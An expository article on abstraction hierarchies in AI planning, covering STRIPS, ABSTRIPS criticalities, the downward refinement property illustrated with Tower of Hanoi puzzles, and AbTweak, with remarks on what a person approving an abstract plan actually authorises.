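# Abstraction Hierarchies and Refinement Guarantees in AI Planning

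## Planning problems, abstract plans and refinement

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find a sequence of actions leading from one situation to another. The program, called a planner, starts with descriptions of the current situation, the goal and the available actions. It returns a plan, which a robot or another program then carries out. The number of possible action sequences grows so quickly with the length of the plan that no planner can try them all except on small problems, and much of the field's history consists of finding ways to avoid doing so.

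Abstraction is one of the oldest techniques in AI planning. The planner sets some detail aside, solves the simpler problem that remains, and then works the detail back in. Bäckström and Jonsson, in *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, trace the idea to Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver of 1959 and to ABSTRIPS, a 1974 robot planner that dealt with the most important conditions first. People plan in much the same way. Yang, Tenenberg and Woods, in *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning*, give the example of someone travelling from Toronto to a conference in Sydney, who would choose flights before working out how to reach the airport. Such an outline is quick to find and easy to read, but it is less obvious what it determines about the detailed plan that replaces it.

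### The STRIPS notation

Most research on the question uses a notation that comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Fikes and Nilsson built the program, described in *STRIPS* (1971), to plan for a robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. They described the world with first-order logic formulas and used a theorem prover to check what was true in it. Today's version is simpler. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) calls STRIPS the standard formalism for planning problems, and *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) defines its tasks in the same notation.

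A *state* is the set of facts that are true at some moment; anything outside the set counts as false. An *operator* is an action with three lists attached. Its preconditions are the facts that must already hold before it can apply. Its add list contains the facts it makes true, and its delete list the facts it makes false. Applying operator *a* to state *s* means striking out the deleted facts and writing in the added ones:

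s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A *goal* is also a set of facts, and any state that contains all of them satisfies it. A *plan* is a sequence of operators in which each operator's preconditions hold in the state where it is applied, and the final state contains the goal. Such a plan is *concrete* because it can be executed as it stands.

Two of Fikes and Nilsson's operators are goto(m, n), which moves the robot from place m to place n, and push(k, m, n), which has the robot push object k from m to n, leaving both at n. Suppose the robot is at a, a box is at b, and the goal is to have the box at c and the robot back at a.

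| Step | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | | robot at a, box at b |
| goto(a, b) | robot at a | robot at a | robot at b | robot at b, box at b |
| push(box, b, c) | robot at b, box at b | robot at b, box at b | robot at c, box at c | robot at c, box at c |
| goto(c, a) | robot at c | robot at c | robot at a | robot at a, box at c |

The push cannot come first, because its precondition "robot at b" is missing from the starting state.

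The box is still at b after the first step because the operator goto has no entry for it. In their technical note *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) deliberately adopted the convention that any fact an operator does not list stays unchanged. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed a separate axiom for each relation that an action left alone, and might have had to prove after every move that the box was still in its place. The convention removes this work, but if the designer forgets to list an effect, the planner's model omits it, and a plan can be correct in the model even though the robot knocks something over when carrying it out. Nilsson and Fikes separated the operators, which change only the planner's model, from the routines that move the robot.

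### Why search is costly

The simplest planner applies every applicable operator to the starting state, then to each resulting state, and so on until it reaches a state containing the goal. Fikes and Nilsson rejected this method because the tree of states becomes far too large. If there are b choices at each step and the plan has d steps, blind search examines about b^d sequences. With b = 5 and d = 12, that is 244,140,625 sequences.

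Suppose the planner knows two states the plan will pass through, one after the fourth step and one after the eighth. It can then run three separate searches of length 4, which examine 3 × 5^4 = 1,875 sequences, about 130,000 times fewer than a single search of length 12. Bergmann and Wilke, in *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language*, give the general form, crediting a 1987 analysis by Richard Korf. A single search for a plan of length n examines on the order of b^n sequences, whereas separate searches for pieces of lengths n1 to nk examine on the order of b^n1 + b^n2 + … + b^nk. The longest piece dominates the sum, so equal pieces save the most. Cutting the twelve steps into pieces of ten, one and one would still leave 9,765,635 sequences.

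The advantage grows as plans get longer. Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, showed that under suitable assumptions the search space grows linearly with the length of the solution rather than exponentially. In the example above, doubling the plan to twenty-four steps while keeping each piece at four steps also doubles the divided search, to 3,750 sequences, while the blind search rises to 5^24, about 60 quadrillion.

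These figures assume two conditions. The first is that the intermediate states are known. Finding them takes a separate search, though a small one here, since an outline of three steps with five choices at each adds only 5^3 = 125 sequences. The second, more troublesome condition is that the pieces are independent, meaning that the planner can solve each one without upsetting the others. If two of the three four-step pieces interact, the planner must search for them jointly, and the number of sequences rises from 1,875 to 5^8 + 5^4 = 391,250. If all three interact, the number returns to 5^12.

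Real planners seldom search this blindly, with or without an outline. STRIPS compared the current state with the goal, looked for operators whose add lists supplied what was missing, and took the preconditions of those operators as new subgoals. In one test, the robot had to turn on a light whose wall switch was out of reach. The program generated a search tree of only 21 nodes, 13 of them on the path to a six-step solution: go to a box, climb onto it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb onto it again, and turn on the light. The plan is correct, but the first climb is unnecessary. Fikes and Nilsson, who designed STRIPS, expected combinatorial growth in the search to make the program fail on problems too far beyond those it could already solve.

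### Skeletons, gaps and backtracking across levels

An abstract plan is a way to obtain the intermediate states. Planners usually construct one by ignoring certain facts. In the box example, if the planner ignores the robot's location, the operator push(box, b, c) applies immediately, the goal reduces to "box at c", and the abstract plan is a single push.

The abstract plan is not executable. Once the planner restores the facts it ignored, the push lacks a precondition (robot at b) and the final state lacks part of the goal (robot at a). In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang describe an abstract solution as a skeletal plan, which the planner refines by solving "gap" subproblems. It looks for operators to insert around the skeleton's steps until every precondition holds. Here goto(a, b) fills the gap before the push and goto(c, a) fills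 the gap after it, giving the three-step plan in the table. With more than two levels, the planner repeats the procedure at each lower level, restoring a little more detail each time, so the plan grows longer and has more gaps to fill.

Ignoring facts does not always leave a useful abstract problem. Bergmann and Wilke's counterexample is a counter that has to go from 0 to 8 using an operator that adds one. The current value is the only fact in the state, so dropping it leaves nothing to solve. They instead group the values into low (0 to 3), medium (4 to 7) and high (8 to 11). The abstract plan goes from low to medium and then to high. Each step takes four increments, so two searches of length 4 replace one of length 8. Refinement has to translate these abstract steps because they are expressed in different terms from the concrete operators, rather than being the same operators with parts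 left out.

A gap in an abstract plan may turn out to be impossible to fill. Suppose the Toronto traveller has a choice of two flights from different airports. Both look equally good at the abstract level, where the planner ignores the need to be at an airport. The planner picks one and goes down a level to plan the journey to its airport. If one bus or street doesn't work, it tries another, which is ordinary backtracking within the gap. If nothing runs to that airport at that hour, all these attempts fail, and the planner must return to the abstract level and choose the other flight. This is *backtracking across levels*, and it discards any work the planner has already done on the other gaps in the abandoned plan. In a hierarchy of several levels, the planner may have to backtrack further up, because the next plan up may have no other refinement that works.

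In *Bridging the Gap Between Refinement and Heuristics in Abstraction*, Bäckström and Jonsson describe it as the lucky case when an abstract plan can be refined just by inserting actions between its steps. Planners must also handle cases where this is not enough. Yang and his co-authors point out that a planner that commits to the first abstract plan it finds may miss an existing solution, so their search strategy prioritizes the most refined plan and spends a smaller share of its effort on maintaining alternatives. This precaution is unnecessary in hierarchies with what Bacchus and Yang call the downward refinement property, because if the problem has a concrete solution, every abstract plan can be refined into one without backtracking across levels.

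### Existence guarantees and constraint guarantees

Given an abstract plan, we can ask whether some concrete plan completes it. A separate question is whether the abstract plan limits which concrete plans count as carrying it out.

An *existence guarantee* assures that at least one refinement of the abstract plan works, meaning that its steps can run in order and reach the goal. A *constraint guarantee* assures that every permitted refinement has some stated property, such as keeping the robot out of a certain room or the total cost under a limit. Neither guarantee implies the other. If a bus runs to the airport, the plan to fly to Sydney has a completion, but the traveller might still take a taxi or a neighbour's car instead. Conversely, a rule that she may use only public transport constrains every completion even on a night when no public transport is running, though it then holds trivially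 because no permitted completion exists.

How tightly an abstract plan constrains its refinements depends on what counts as a refinement. If the planner may insert any steps it likes, push(box, b, c) constrains very little. The robot could push the box to c, push it on to d, bring it back to c and return to a, and the plan would still contain the original step. Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, rules out this detour by working with hierarchies in which no refinement changes a fact that the abstract plan has established, so once the box is at c it has to stay there. Knoblock is explicit that this property does not guarantee that a refinement exists. Hierarchical task networks instead restrict refinement by giving each abstract task a list of permitted expansions. Under the definition that Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues (2026) use in *Lose the Order,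 Keep the Hierarchy*, a plan that reaches the goal is a solution only if the listed expansions generate it.

Planning researchers have mostly asked whether an abstract plan has a refinement, because search takes so much time. In *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, Bäckström and Jonsson judge an abstraction by whether it reduces total time. They add that few methods, if any, guarantee this, and they describe backtracking between levels as a typical cause of slowdowns and a very active research topic. Knoblock's constraint on refinements also reduced search time, since a planner that cannot disturb its earlier work does not have to redo it. Researchers working with language models have also recently studied whether refinements exist. *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) describes a check that tries to refine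 a high-level plan and reports an error when an abstract action has no concrete counterpart or the refined sequence fails to reach the goal.

A person who approves a plan gives permission before knowing which completion will follow, so in effect the permission covers all of them. The planner, by contrast, needs only one completion that works and can discard the rest. If no completion exists, the approver has lost some time, but if the software picks an unwelcome one, the approver has authorised something without having seen it.

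Some working systems already use this kind of approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plan-level approval, in which one decision about an abstract plan replaces a prompt at every step, and notes that the coding agent Devin asks for a review of its plan and later for a separate review of the code. In the automated laboratory of *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), before running a series of experiments, an agent shows a card listing the sample wells it may touch, the objective, the budget of injections and the method. Nothing reaches the instrument until a person clicks Approve. The agent then works without further permission, while the software checks each submission against the approved terms. The software therefore enforces a constraint guarantee during the work, as far as its checks are sound, but there is no existence guarantee,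 because the agent can respect every limit on the card, use up the injections and still miss the objective.

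## ABSTRIPS: planning a robot's route from the most important conditions down

In the example of the robot and the box, a person decided which facts to ignore. ABSTRIPS was the first planner to automate most of that decision. *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1973; journal version 1974) introduced it as a modification of STRIPS that derives a series of abstraction levels from an ordinary STRIPS description of a domain and then plans with them. Sacerdoti's *Automatic Problem Solving* credits the underlying tactic to an early version of the General Problem Solver. That program looked for proofs in symbolic logic by first ignoring the connectives and the order of the symbols, then used the simplified proof as a skeleton for a full one.

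ABSTRIPS simplifies a problem only by dropping preconditions. Its operators keep their add and delete lists, and its states keep all their facts. The goal also stays the same, unlike in the box example, which dropped the robot's location from the goal. An abstract step is therefore an ordinary operator that the planner may apply before all its preconditions hold. For example, the robot can push a box that is in another room or walk through a closed door. A macro-operator, by contrast, combines several concrete steps into one.

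### Deciding what counts as a detail

In ABSTRIPS, every precondition of every operator has a number called its criticality. At each level, the planner considers only the preconditions whose criticality is at or above that level's number and assumes the rest already hold. It starts with the highest number and works down until it considers every precondition.

The designer of the domain first ranks the kinds of condition in rough order of importance, and ABSTRIPS then corrects this ranking to assign each condition a criticality. It gives the maximum criticality to conditions that no operator can change. It then goes through the remaining conditions from the most important down. For each one, it assumes that the more important conditions hold and looks for a short plan that achieves the condition. If it finds one, the condition is a detail and keeps the designer's rank as its criticality. If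 it doesn't, the condition gets a criticality higher than any of the ranks.

Take an operator for turning on a lamp, with four preconditions that the designer has ranked from 4 down to 1.

| Precondition | Rank | Result of the test | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| the object is a lamp | 4 | no operator can change this | 6 |
| the robot is in the same room as the lamp | 3 | no short plan, since the robot may be several rooms away | 5 |
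| the lamp is plugged in | 2 | short plan, once the robot is in the room: go to the lamp and plug it in | 2 |
| the robot is next to the lamp | 1 | short plan: cross the room | 1 |

At level 6 the planner checks only that the object is a lamp. If it is a chair, no plan can change that, so it makes sense to check this first. At level 5 the planner also has to get the robot into the right room. No precondition of this operator has a criticality of 4 or 3, so the next condition comes at level 2, where the planner makes sure the lamp is plugged in. The planner deals with the short walk across the room last.

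Criticality thus measures how hard a condition is to bring about, which may have little to do with how much it matters to the people in the building. Plugging in a lamp is a detail even if the cable then lies across a doorway where someone will trip over it. A person who approves an ABSTRIPS plan at level 5 has seen the parts that need the most planning, but easy actions with bad consequences tend to appear at lower levels, which that person hasn't seen.

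The procedure has limits even as a way to reduce search. ABSTRIPS builds a single hierarchy for a whole domain, so a door has the same place in it whether the task is to move boxes or to lock up. Knoblock also objects that every changeable condition without a short plan ends up on the same level. Most of the planning then happens at that level, and the hierarchy does not divide it further.

Another objection is that a short plan can still be hard to find. Sacerdoti wanted the details to be conditions that a simple plan could achieve, and he judged simplicity by the plan's length. Bundy, Giunchiglia and colleagues raise the objection in *Calculating Criticalities* with an example from manufacturing, where the goal is to shape, drill and paint an object. Any object can be shaped or drilled, but only a steel one can be painted. The plan has only a few steps, yet a planner that leaves the painting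 until last may work out how to shape and drill one object after another before it happens on a steel one. Bundy and his co-authors therefore estimate numerically how hard each condition is to achieve. They count a condition as harder if fewer operators achieve it or if those operators have more preconditions.

### Length-first search

Once it has the criticalities, ABSTRIPS plans all the way from the starting state to the goal at one level before it adds any detail. Sacerdoti called this length-first search. A planner that instead worked out each step completely before moving to the next could settle every movement on the way to the first door and only later discover that the route beyond it was a dead end.

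At the next level down, ABSTRIPS fills the gaps in the outline in order, starting each one from the state that results from the step before it. If it cannot fill a gap, it returns to the level above, rules out the step that led to the failure, and continues searching for another plan.

This arrangement has a weakness, because the planner returns to the higher level without the reason for the failure. If the Toronto traveller used a planner that worked like ABSTRIPS, it would cross off a flight whose airport she could not reach, but would not record that the transport was missing. It could easily choose another flight leaving the same airport ten minutes later, and would have to return to the lower level to discover the same obstacle.

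Other planners of the period kept this information. Sacerdoti describes a program by Fahlman that planned how to build complicated structures out of blocks. The program attached a "gripe handler" to each choice it made. When a line of action failed, it generated a description of the failure and called the handlers, most recent first, to check whether any had a specific remedy. It could therefore return to the choice that caused the failure even if it had made many others since. The traveller's planner could have avoided the second flight if it had worked this way.

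### Two boxes and a robot in room RUNI

In the sample problem for ABSTRIPS, the robot has to bring two boxes together and finish in a room named RUNI. The planner produces four versions of the plan. Knoblock lists the conditions on each level of the ABSTRIPS hierarchy for this kind of robot domain, so we can see what each version leaves out.

| Conditions the planner attends to | Steps in the plan | What the plan still hides |
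|---|---|---|
| only facts that no operator can change, such as which rooms a door connects | 2 | which rooms the robot and boxes must be in before each step, whether doors are open, walking up to things |
| also the rooms that the robot and boxes are in, and other conditions without a short plan | 5 | doors that the robot can easily open, walking up to things |
| also whether those doors are open | 7 | walking up to things |
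| all preconditions | 11 | nothing that the model contains |

Each of the plan's two steps achieves one part of the goal. One brings the boxes together, and the other takes the robot into RUNI. Neither step depends on where the robot is beforehand, because the planner is ignoring every precondition that an action could change.

When the planner restores the conditions about rooms, the plan grows to five steps. The robot cannot push one box up to another unless the boxes are in the same room, and it cannot enter RUNI through a door unless it is in the room on the other side. A reader could trace the robot's general route on a floor plan, but the plan has no step for opening a door, although the robot may have to pass through a closed one.

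Opening a door first appears in the seven-step plan. The final plan adds four more steps, for conditions such as the robot standing next to the door it is about to open or the box it is about to push. The five-step plan therefore lacks six of the final eleven steps. If someone who cared about the doors had approved the five-step plan, the planner would have needed their approval again at the next level, for the seven-step plan. ABSTRIPS had no reason to mark this change as significant, because it treats a door that is easy to open as a detail.

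The division into levels made the problem much faster to solve. ABSTRIPS generated 60 search nodes and took 5 minutes 28 seconds, while plain STRIPS generated 119 nodes and ran for more than 30 minutes. ABSTRIPS therefore not only generated fewer nodes but also spent less time on each, about 5.5 seconds on average against at least 15 for STRIPS. A likely explanation is that STRIPS used a theorem prover to check preconditions, and there are fewer preconditions to prove at the abstract levels.

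Results on other problems depended on their difficulty. On the easiest, ABSTRIPS took 1 minute 54 seconds and STRIPS took 1 minute 40 seconds. STRIPS had so little searching to do that ABSTRIPS's repeated passes through the plan took more time than they saved. On the hardest, ABSTRIPS found a solution in 6 minutes 41 seconds, while STRIPS failed after 20 minutes. These results are good evidence that the levels helped with long robot errands, but weaker evidence for the method of choosing the levels, because the problems may not have contained the kind of conflict that the short-plan test overlooks.

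### When the details interfere with one another

The original account of how ABSTRIPS chose its levels was vague, so Knoblock (1992) reconstructed the algorithm in *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* before analysing it. He found that it implicitly assumes the details are independent of one another, and concluded that ABSTRIPS can slow the planner down when they are not.

The assumption comes from the short-plan test, which checks one condition at a time. Suppose a room has two lamps and a single socket, and the goal is to light both lamps. A robot in the room can plug in either lamp within a few steps, so "plugged in" passes the test and becomes a detail. The abstract plan is to turn on one lamp and then the other. During refinement, the planner plugs in the first lamp and turns it on, but it can plug in the second only by unplugging the first, which goes out. Reversing the order doesn't help. No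 concrete plan can light both lamps, even though either one is easy to plug in by itself.

Conflicts also arise in problems that have a solution. Knoblock gives an example from the STRIPS robot domain with five goals: box A must be in room 1, box B in room 6, and the robot in room 3, and two doors must be closed, one between rooms 1 and 2 and the other between rooms 5 and 6. This is difficult because the robot has to close the doors after moving the boxes and has to be on the correct side when it does so.

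Because ABSTRIPS keeps the whole goal at every level, it has to plan for the closed doors at an abstract level, where it ignores the preconditions about whether doors are open. The planner therefore moves box A into room 1, closes the door, and sends the robot out through the closed door. One level down, the planner restores the condition that a door must be open before the robot can go through it, and meets that condition in the easiest way, by opening the door. This undoes one of the goals that the abstract plan had achieved. The planner must then either add a step to close the door again or backtrack and look for a different plan.

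The short-plan test gave no warning because it does not check whether a door needs to stay closed for some other reason. It checks only whether a short plan can open the door, and a robot beside a closed door can open it in one step. In the RUNI problem this made no difference, since the goal concerned only the boxes and the robot, and any door could be left open.

To measure the effect of the ABSTRIPS levels, Knoblock gave them to PRODIGY, a general-purpose planner. Without abstraction, PRODIGY solved the five-goal problem in 14.5 seconds after searching 259 nodes. With the ABSTRIPS levels, it needed 83.0 seconds and 1,631 nodes, but found a plan of 19 steps instead of 25. Across 200 randomly generated problems, 197 of which had a solution, the levels made PRODIGY significantly slower on average and its plans significantly shorter.

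These times probably exaggerate how badly ABSTRIPS itself would have done. PRODIGY searches depth-first, following one line of action as far as it can before it tries another. STRIPS used best-first search, which can switch to whichever partial plan looks most promising. It would probably have wasted less effort on an abstract plan that failed during refinement. Knoblock acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair for this reason. The comparison still shows that a poorly chosen hierarchy can be worse than none, even in the robot domain where ABSTRIPS had done well.

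The reopened door also matters for approval. Someone who had read the abstract plan would have seen the robot close the door and leave, and could reasonably have expected the door to stay closed. ABSTRIPS does not require its refinements to keep it closed. Even if the planner repairs the plan by closing the door again, which restores the final state the person approved, the door will have been open in the meantime. If it was closed to keep a dog in room 1, the dog may already have got out. Knoblock's own system, ALPINE, avoids the conflict by handling the doors and the robot's movements between rooms at the same level.

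## The two-disk Tower of Hanoi: when every abstract plan can be completed

In the example with two lamps and one socket, the planner finds an abstract plan for a problem that has no concrete solution. But an ABSTRIPS-type hierarchy only drops preconditions, so if a concrete plan exists, some chain of abstract plans leads down to it. This is the *upward solution property*, and Bacchus and Yang credit the result to Tenenberg, whose *Abstraction in Planning* appeared in 1991.

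A guarantee in the other direction, that every abstract plan can be refined into a concrete one, holds only in some hierarchies. The two-disk Tower of Hanoi is enough to show how hierarchies differ in this respect.

### Working upwards from a concrete plan

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Suppose there are two disks, both on peg 1, and the goal is to have both on peg 3. The shortest solution has three moves:

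1. small disk from peg 1 to peg 2
2. big disk from peg 1 to peg 3
3. small disk from peg 2 to peg 3

The only precondition for moving the small disk is that it is on the peg it leaves. To move, the big disk must also be on the peg it leaves, and the small disk must be on neither that peg nor the destination peg.

Suppose the abstract level ignores where the small disk is. Deleting every condition about the small disk turns the concrete plan into an abstract one. All three moves can still run, because each has the same preconditions or fewer. If the planner applied operator a in state S, then Pre(a) ⊆ S. Level i keeps only part of Pre(a), so that part is also contained in S. The small disk's moves now have no effect, so they can be deleted too. This leaves a single move of the big disk from peg 1 to peg 3, which solves the abstract problem. The argument works for any assignment of criticalities,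 even a poor one.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, a robot picks up a box, carries it to a door, puts it down, opens the door, picks the box up again and goes through. If the abstract level ignores whether doors are open, the robot doesn't need to open the door. It also doesn't need to put the box down and pick it up again, because it did that only to free its hands.

One practical consequence, which Yang and Tenenberg point out in *ABTWEAK*, is that a problem with no solution at one level has none at any level below. Finding a solution at an abstract level does not by itself guarantee that one exists at the levels below.

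The argument assumes that the planner may use an operator for any of its effects. Some planners save time by using each operator only for its main effect. For example, they push a box only to move the box, even though pushing it into the next room also moves the robot there. Suppose a concrete plan pushes a box through two doors in a row, so that the first push also brings the robot to where the second one starts. At a level that includes the robot's room but ignores the box's, the first push no longer has its main effect. The planner may not use it just to move the robot, and without it the second push cannot begin. Yang and colleagues restored the upward solution property for such planners by requiring an operator's main effects to have criticalities at least as high as those of its side effects.

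### What counts as a refinement

The upward solution property is of little use without some restriction on how the abstract and concrete plans are related. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) objects that the property by itself states no relationship between them. A planner could discard the abstract plan, solve the concrete problem from scratch and call the result a refinement, in which case the abstract plan would have saved it no work.

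Bacchus and Yang therefore use a stricter definition, adapted from *Characterizing abstraction hierarchies for planning* (Knoblock, Tenenberg and Yang, 1991). It relies on the idea of a *well-justified* plan, which becomes incorrect if any single step is removed. The three-move solution to the puzzle is well-justified, but it would not be if it included a useless step, such as having the robot in the next room open a door.

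This test checks one step at a time, so it misses steps that are useless only as a group. In the box example, suppose the abstract level ignores the door but still tracks whether the robot's hands are free. The robot cannot skip only putting the box down, because its hands would be full when it had to pick the box up again. It cannot skip only picking the box up, because it would leave the box behind. The plan is therefore well-justified, although the robot could skip both steps together. Fink's *Justified Plans and Ordered Hierarchies* compares four ways of removing useless steps and proves that finding the best possible result is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Bacchus and Yang settle for the one-step test, which is easy to run.

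They then define a *monotonic refinement*. The refined plan is reduced by dropping the conditions that the abstract level ignores, then removing steps that have become unnecessary until the plan is well-justified. The refinement is monotonic if this gives back the original abstract plan. The three-move solution is a monotonic refinement of the plan that moves only the big disk, because the planner added the other two moves only to satisfy conditions that the abstract level ignores.

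In an ABSTRIPS-type hierarchy, every solvable problem has a chain of monotonic refinements from the top level to the bottom. A planner can therefore consider only monotonic refinements and still find a solution. It may have to try several abstract plans before it finds one that begins such a chain.

A hierarchy has the *downward refinement property*, or DRP, if, whenever a problem has a concrete solution, every well-justified abstract plan for it has a monotonic refinement at the next level down. The same holds at each lower level, so the planner never has to backtrack across levels. The guarantee doesn't cover the two lamps and the single socket, because that problem has no solution.

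### The same puzzle with two hierarchies

The two-disk puzzle allows two obvious hierarchies, one with the big disk's position at the abstract level and one with the small disk's. In both, the lower level restores the other disk's position. Bacchus and Yang, unlike ABSTRIPS, drop low-level conditions from the goal as well as from the operators, so each abstract goal concerns only one disk.

With the big disk at the abstract level, an abstract plan is a route for that disk from peg 1 to peg 3. A route through peg 2 is roundabout but still well-justified, because neither of its two moves works without the other.

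| Abstract plan | Monotonic refinement |
|---|---|
| big 1→3 | small 1→2, big 1→3, small 2→3 |
| big 1→2, big 2→3 | small 1→3, big 1→2, small 3→1, big 2→3, small 1→3 |

Longer routes work the same way. Each time the big disk moves, the small one has to be on the third peg. The small disk can always get there in at most one move, because the big disk never blocks it. Every abstract plan can therefore be completed, so the hierarchy has the DRP.

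With the small disk at the abstract level, the shortest abstract plan is to move it from peg 1 to peg 3. At the lower level, the planner also has to get the big disk to peg 3, and it runs into trouble on both sides of this move:

- Before the move, the small disk is on top of the big one, which cannot move.
- After the move, the small disk is on peg 3. The big disk can go to peg 2, but it cannot go to peg 3.

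The small disk therefore has to move more than once. When the big disk enters peg 3, the small disk must be on neither peg 3 nor the peg the big disk is leaving. If the big disk moves straight from peg 1, the small disk must be on peg 2, which gives the three-move solution. Dropping the big disk's position from that solution leaves small 1→2, small 2→3. Neither move can be removed by itself, so this is a different abstract plan from the one the planner started with.

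The big disk could instead come from peg 2 while the small disk is on peg 1. The small disk must then have left peg 1 earlier so the big disk could move, and come back afterward. The shortest example is small 1→3, big 1→2, small 3→1, big 2→3, small 1→3. Without the big disk's moves, the small disk goes from peg 1 to peg 3, back to peg 1 and to peg 3 again. Removing any one of these moves breaks the sequence, so this doesn't reduce to the original plan either.

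The one-move abstract plan thus has no monotonic refinement, even though the problem has a three-move solution, so the hierarchy lacks the DRP. The hierarchy still has the upward solution property, because the two-move plan that takes the small disk through peg 2 has a refinement. But a planner that prefers short plans will try the one-move plan first. A person asked to approve one of the two plans would probably choose it too, since the stop at peg 2 looks like a wasted move at the abstract level.

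Whether the five-move solution counts as a monotonic refinement depends on how refinement is defined. A test that could remove useless steps in groups would delete the small disk's return trip, leave small 1→3, and so accept the solution. Someone who had approved "small disk to peg 3" would then have authorised a plan in which the disk reaches peg 3, leaves it and later returns.

### Checking for the property in advance

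A designer would like to know whether a hierarchy has the DRP before using it. Checking every abstract plan is infeasible, so the available tests are based on the gaps between steps. A hierarchy is guaranteed to have the DRP if, after any step of an abstract plan, the planner can achieve all the missing details that the next step needs without disturbing the facts that hold at the abstract level between the two steps.

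*Complete independence* is the most demanding way to ensure this. It requires every detail to have an operator that supplies it without needing or disturbing any other detail or any higher-level fact. If a robot must switch on its headlight and lower its arm before it enters a tunnel, and can do either at any time, the planner can supply these details one by one. A program can check for complete independence by comparing the operators' lists. The two-disk puzzle fails the check even with the big disk at the higher level, because details about the small disk affect one another. Moving the small disk off peg 1 may put it on peg 3, and the big disk may need both pegs clear.

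*Complete low-level connectivity* allows the details to interact, as long as the planner can get from any arrangement of them to any other without changing a higher-level fact. The puzzle meets this condition when the big disk is at the higher level of abstraction, because the small disk can move from any peg to any other. A building whose doors the robot can open but not close does not meet it, but this is harmless if no step or goal requires a closed door.

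*Necessary connectivity* is more general because it covers only the gaps that could occur in an abstract plan. It requires that, whenever one operator might follow another in such a plan, the planner can get from the result of the first to the preconditions of the second. The building with doors that never close can satisfy this condition.

Both connectivity conditions are hard to check because they don't limit the length of the connecting plan. Deciding whether a plan of any length exists is itself a planning problem, and it can be as hard as the one the hierarchy was supposed to simplify. Bacchus and Yang therefore check necessary connectivity only for connecting plans of up to k steps. For each pair of operators that could be neighbours, the program works out what must be true after the first has run. It then searches for a sequence of up to k lower-level operators that achieves all the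 second operator's preconditions at that level and changes nothing at a higher level.

With the big disk at the top of the hierarchy, there are six possible moves of that disk and so 36 ordered pairs of moves. Only 12 of these pairs can occur, because the second move must start from the peg where the first ended. In six of them the big disk goes straight back, and the small disk is already out of the way. In the other six it goes on to the third peg, where the small disk sits and must first be moved once, so every pair passes with k = 1.

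If there are N operators, the program examines at most N² pairs and roughly N^k sequences for each. The running time is therefore polynomial in N for a fixed k, but it grows exponentially with k. A hierarchy that passes is certain to have the DRP, but one that fails may still have it, because the program doesn't check connecting plans longer than k steps.

The test resembles the search for short plans in ABSTRIPS but is stricter. The planner must be able to achieve together all the details that a step needs, and the connecting plan may not undo anything at a higher level. The test would therefore have flagged the problem with the two lamps, if the abstract level tracks which lamps are lit.

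Bacchus and Yang also applied the test to earlier successes. Knoblock had reported large reductions in search on the Tower of Hanoi, an extended version of the STRIPS robot domain and a machine-shop scheduling problem. The hierarchies in all three pass the test, so they have the DRP. They also have *ordered monotonicity*, which stops added steps from changing higher-level facts, because Knoblock designed them to have it. His results therefore cannot show how much of the reduction came from either property alone.

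Most hierarchies lack the DRP. Bacchus and Yang call it a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice", and *The Fast Downward Planning System* also states that designers can rarely guarantee it in real planning domains. For example, if the abstract level ignores the state of the doors, a single door that will not open is enough to break the property, because the planner may choose a route through it when another route was available. Bacchus and Yang therefore went on to model how much search is needed when only some abstract plans can be refined.

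Bäckström and Jonsson found that no earlier general condition fully captured when a planner can avoid backtracking between levels, and they distinguish three versions of the idea. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024), which uses a richer logical language, gives a soundness condition under which a planner can refine the steps of a high-level plan one by one without backtracking. Such conditions work by giving the planner freedom over the details, so more details are still undecided when someone approves the abstract plan.

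### AbTweak and the three-disk puzzle

Yang and Tenenberg's planner AbTweak applies these ideas. It combines ABSTRIPS-type levels with Tweak, David Chapman's planner, which leaves the order of two steps open until the plan requires a particular order. For instance, if a carpenter has to drill a hole in a block and nail a plate to it, Tweak fixes the order only if a nail would stick out into the hole.

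AbTweak's hierarchy may lack the DRP, and a search for a refinement that doesn't exist may never end. AbTweak therefore uses a search strategy called Left-Wedge, which favours the most refined plans without discarding the alternatives.

Yang, Tenenberg and Woods (1995), in *On the Implementation and Evaluation of AbTweak*, tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with three disks. The most natural hierarchy takes the large disk first, then the medium one, then the small one. It has the DRP, and its plans grow from one move to three and then to the full seven. Left-Wedge found a solution after expanding 57 nodes in 38.2 seconds, while a breadth-first search that treated abstract and detailed plans equally expanded 471 nodes in 252.2 seconds.

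In two other hierarchies, which put the medium disk above the large one, the DRP fails for the same reason as in the two-disk puzzle. Left-Wedge reduced the number of nodes from 166 to 86 in one and from 295 to 94 in the other. These savings are smaller than the eightfold reduction in the natural hierarchy, as expected, because Left-Wedge relies on its early abstract plans being good.

AbTweak can also reject any refinement that undoes what an abstract plan has achieved for its later steps. This protection made the largest difference in hierarchies without the DRP. In the two hierarchies with the medium disk above the large one, AbTweak expanded 86 and 94 nodes with protection and more than 1,000 without it. In the natural hierarchy it expanded 57 nodes either way, because the added steps never undid anything the abstract plan had achieved, and the checks raised the time from 30.5 to 38.2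 seconds. With the small disk above the medium one and the large disk last, AbTweak did worse than Tweak without abstraction, even with both techniques.

Yang and colleagues also devised a version of the puzzle, with one small disk and two medium disks, in which none of the natural hierarchies has the DRP. The player may move both medium disks together, but may move one alone only to a peg without the other. If the abstract level tracks only one of the medium disks, the planner can send it to peg 3 alone, and the other can then never join it. Protection still reduced the search, from 69 nodes to 27 in the best of the three hierarchies and from about 1,000 to 70 and 84 in the other two.

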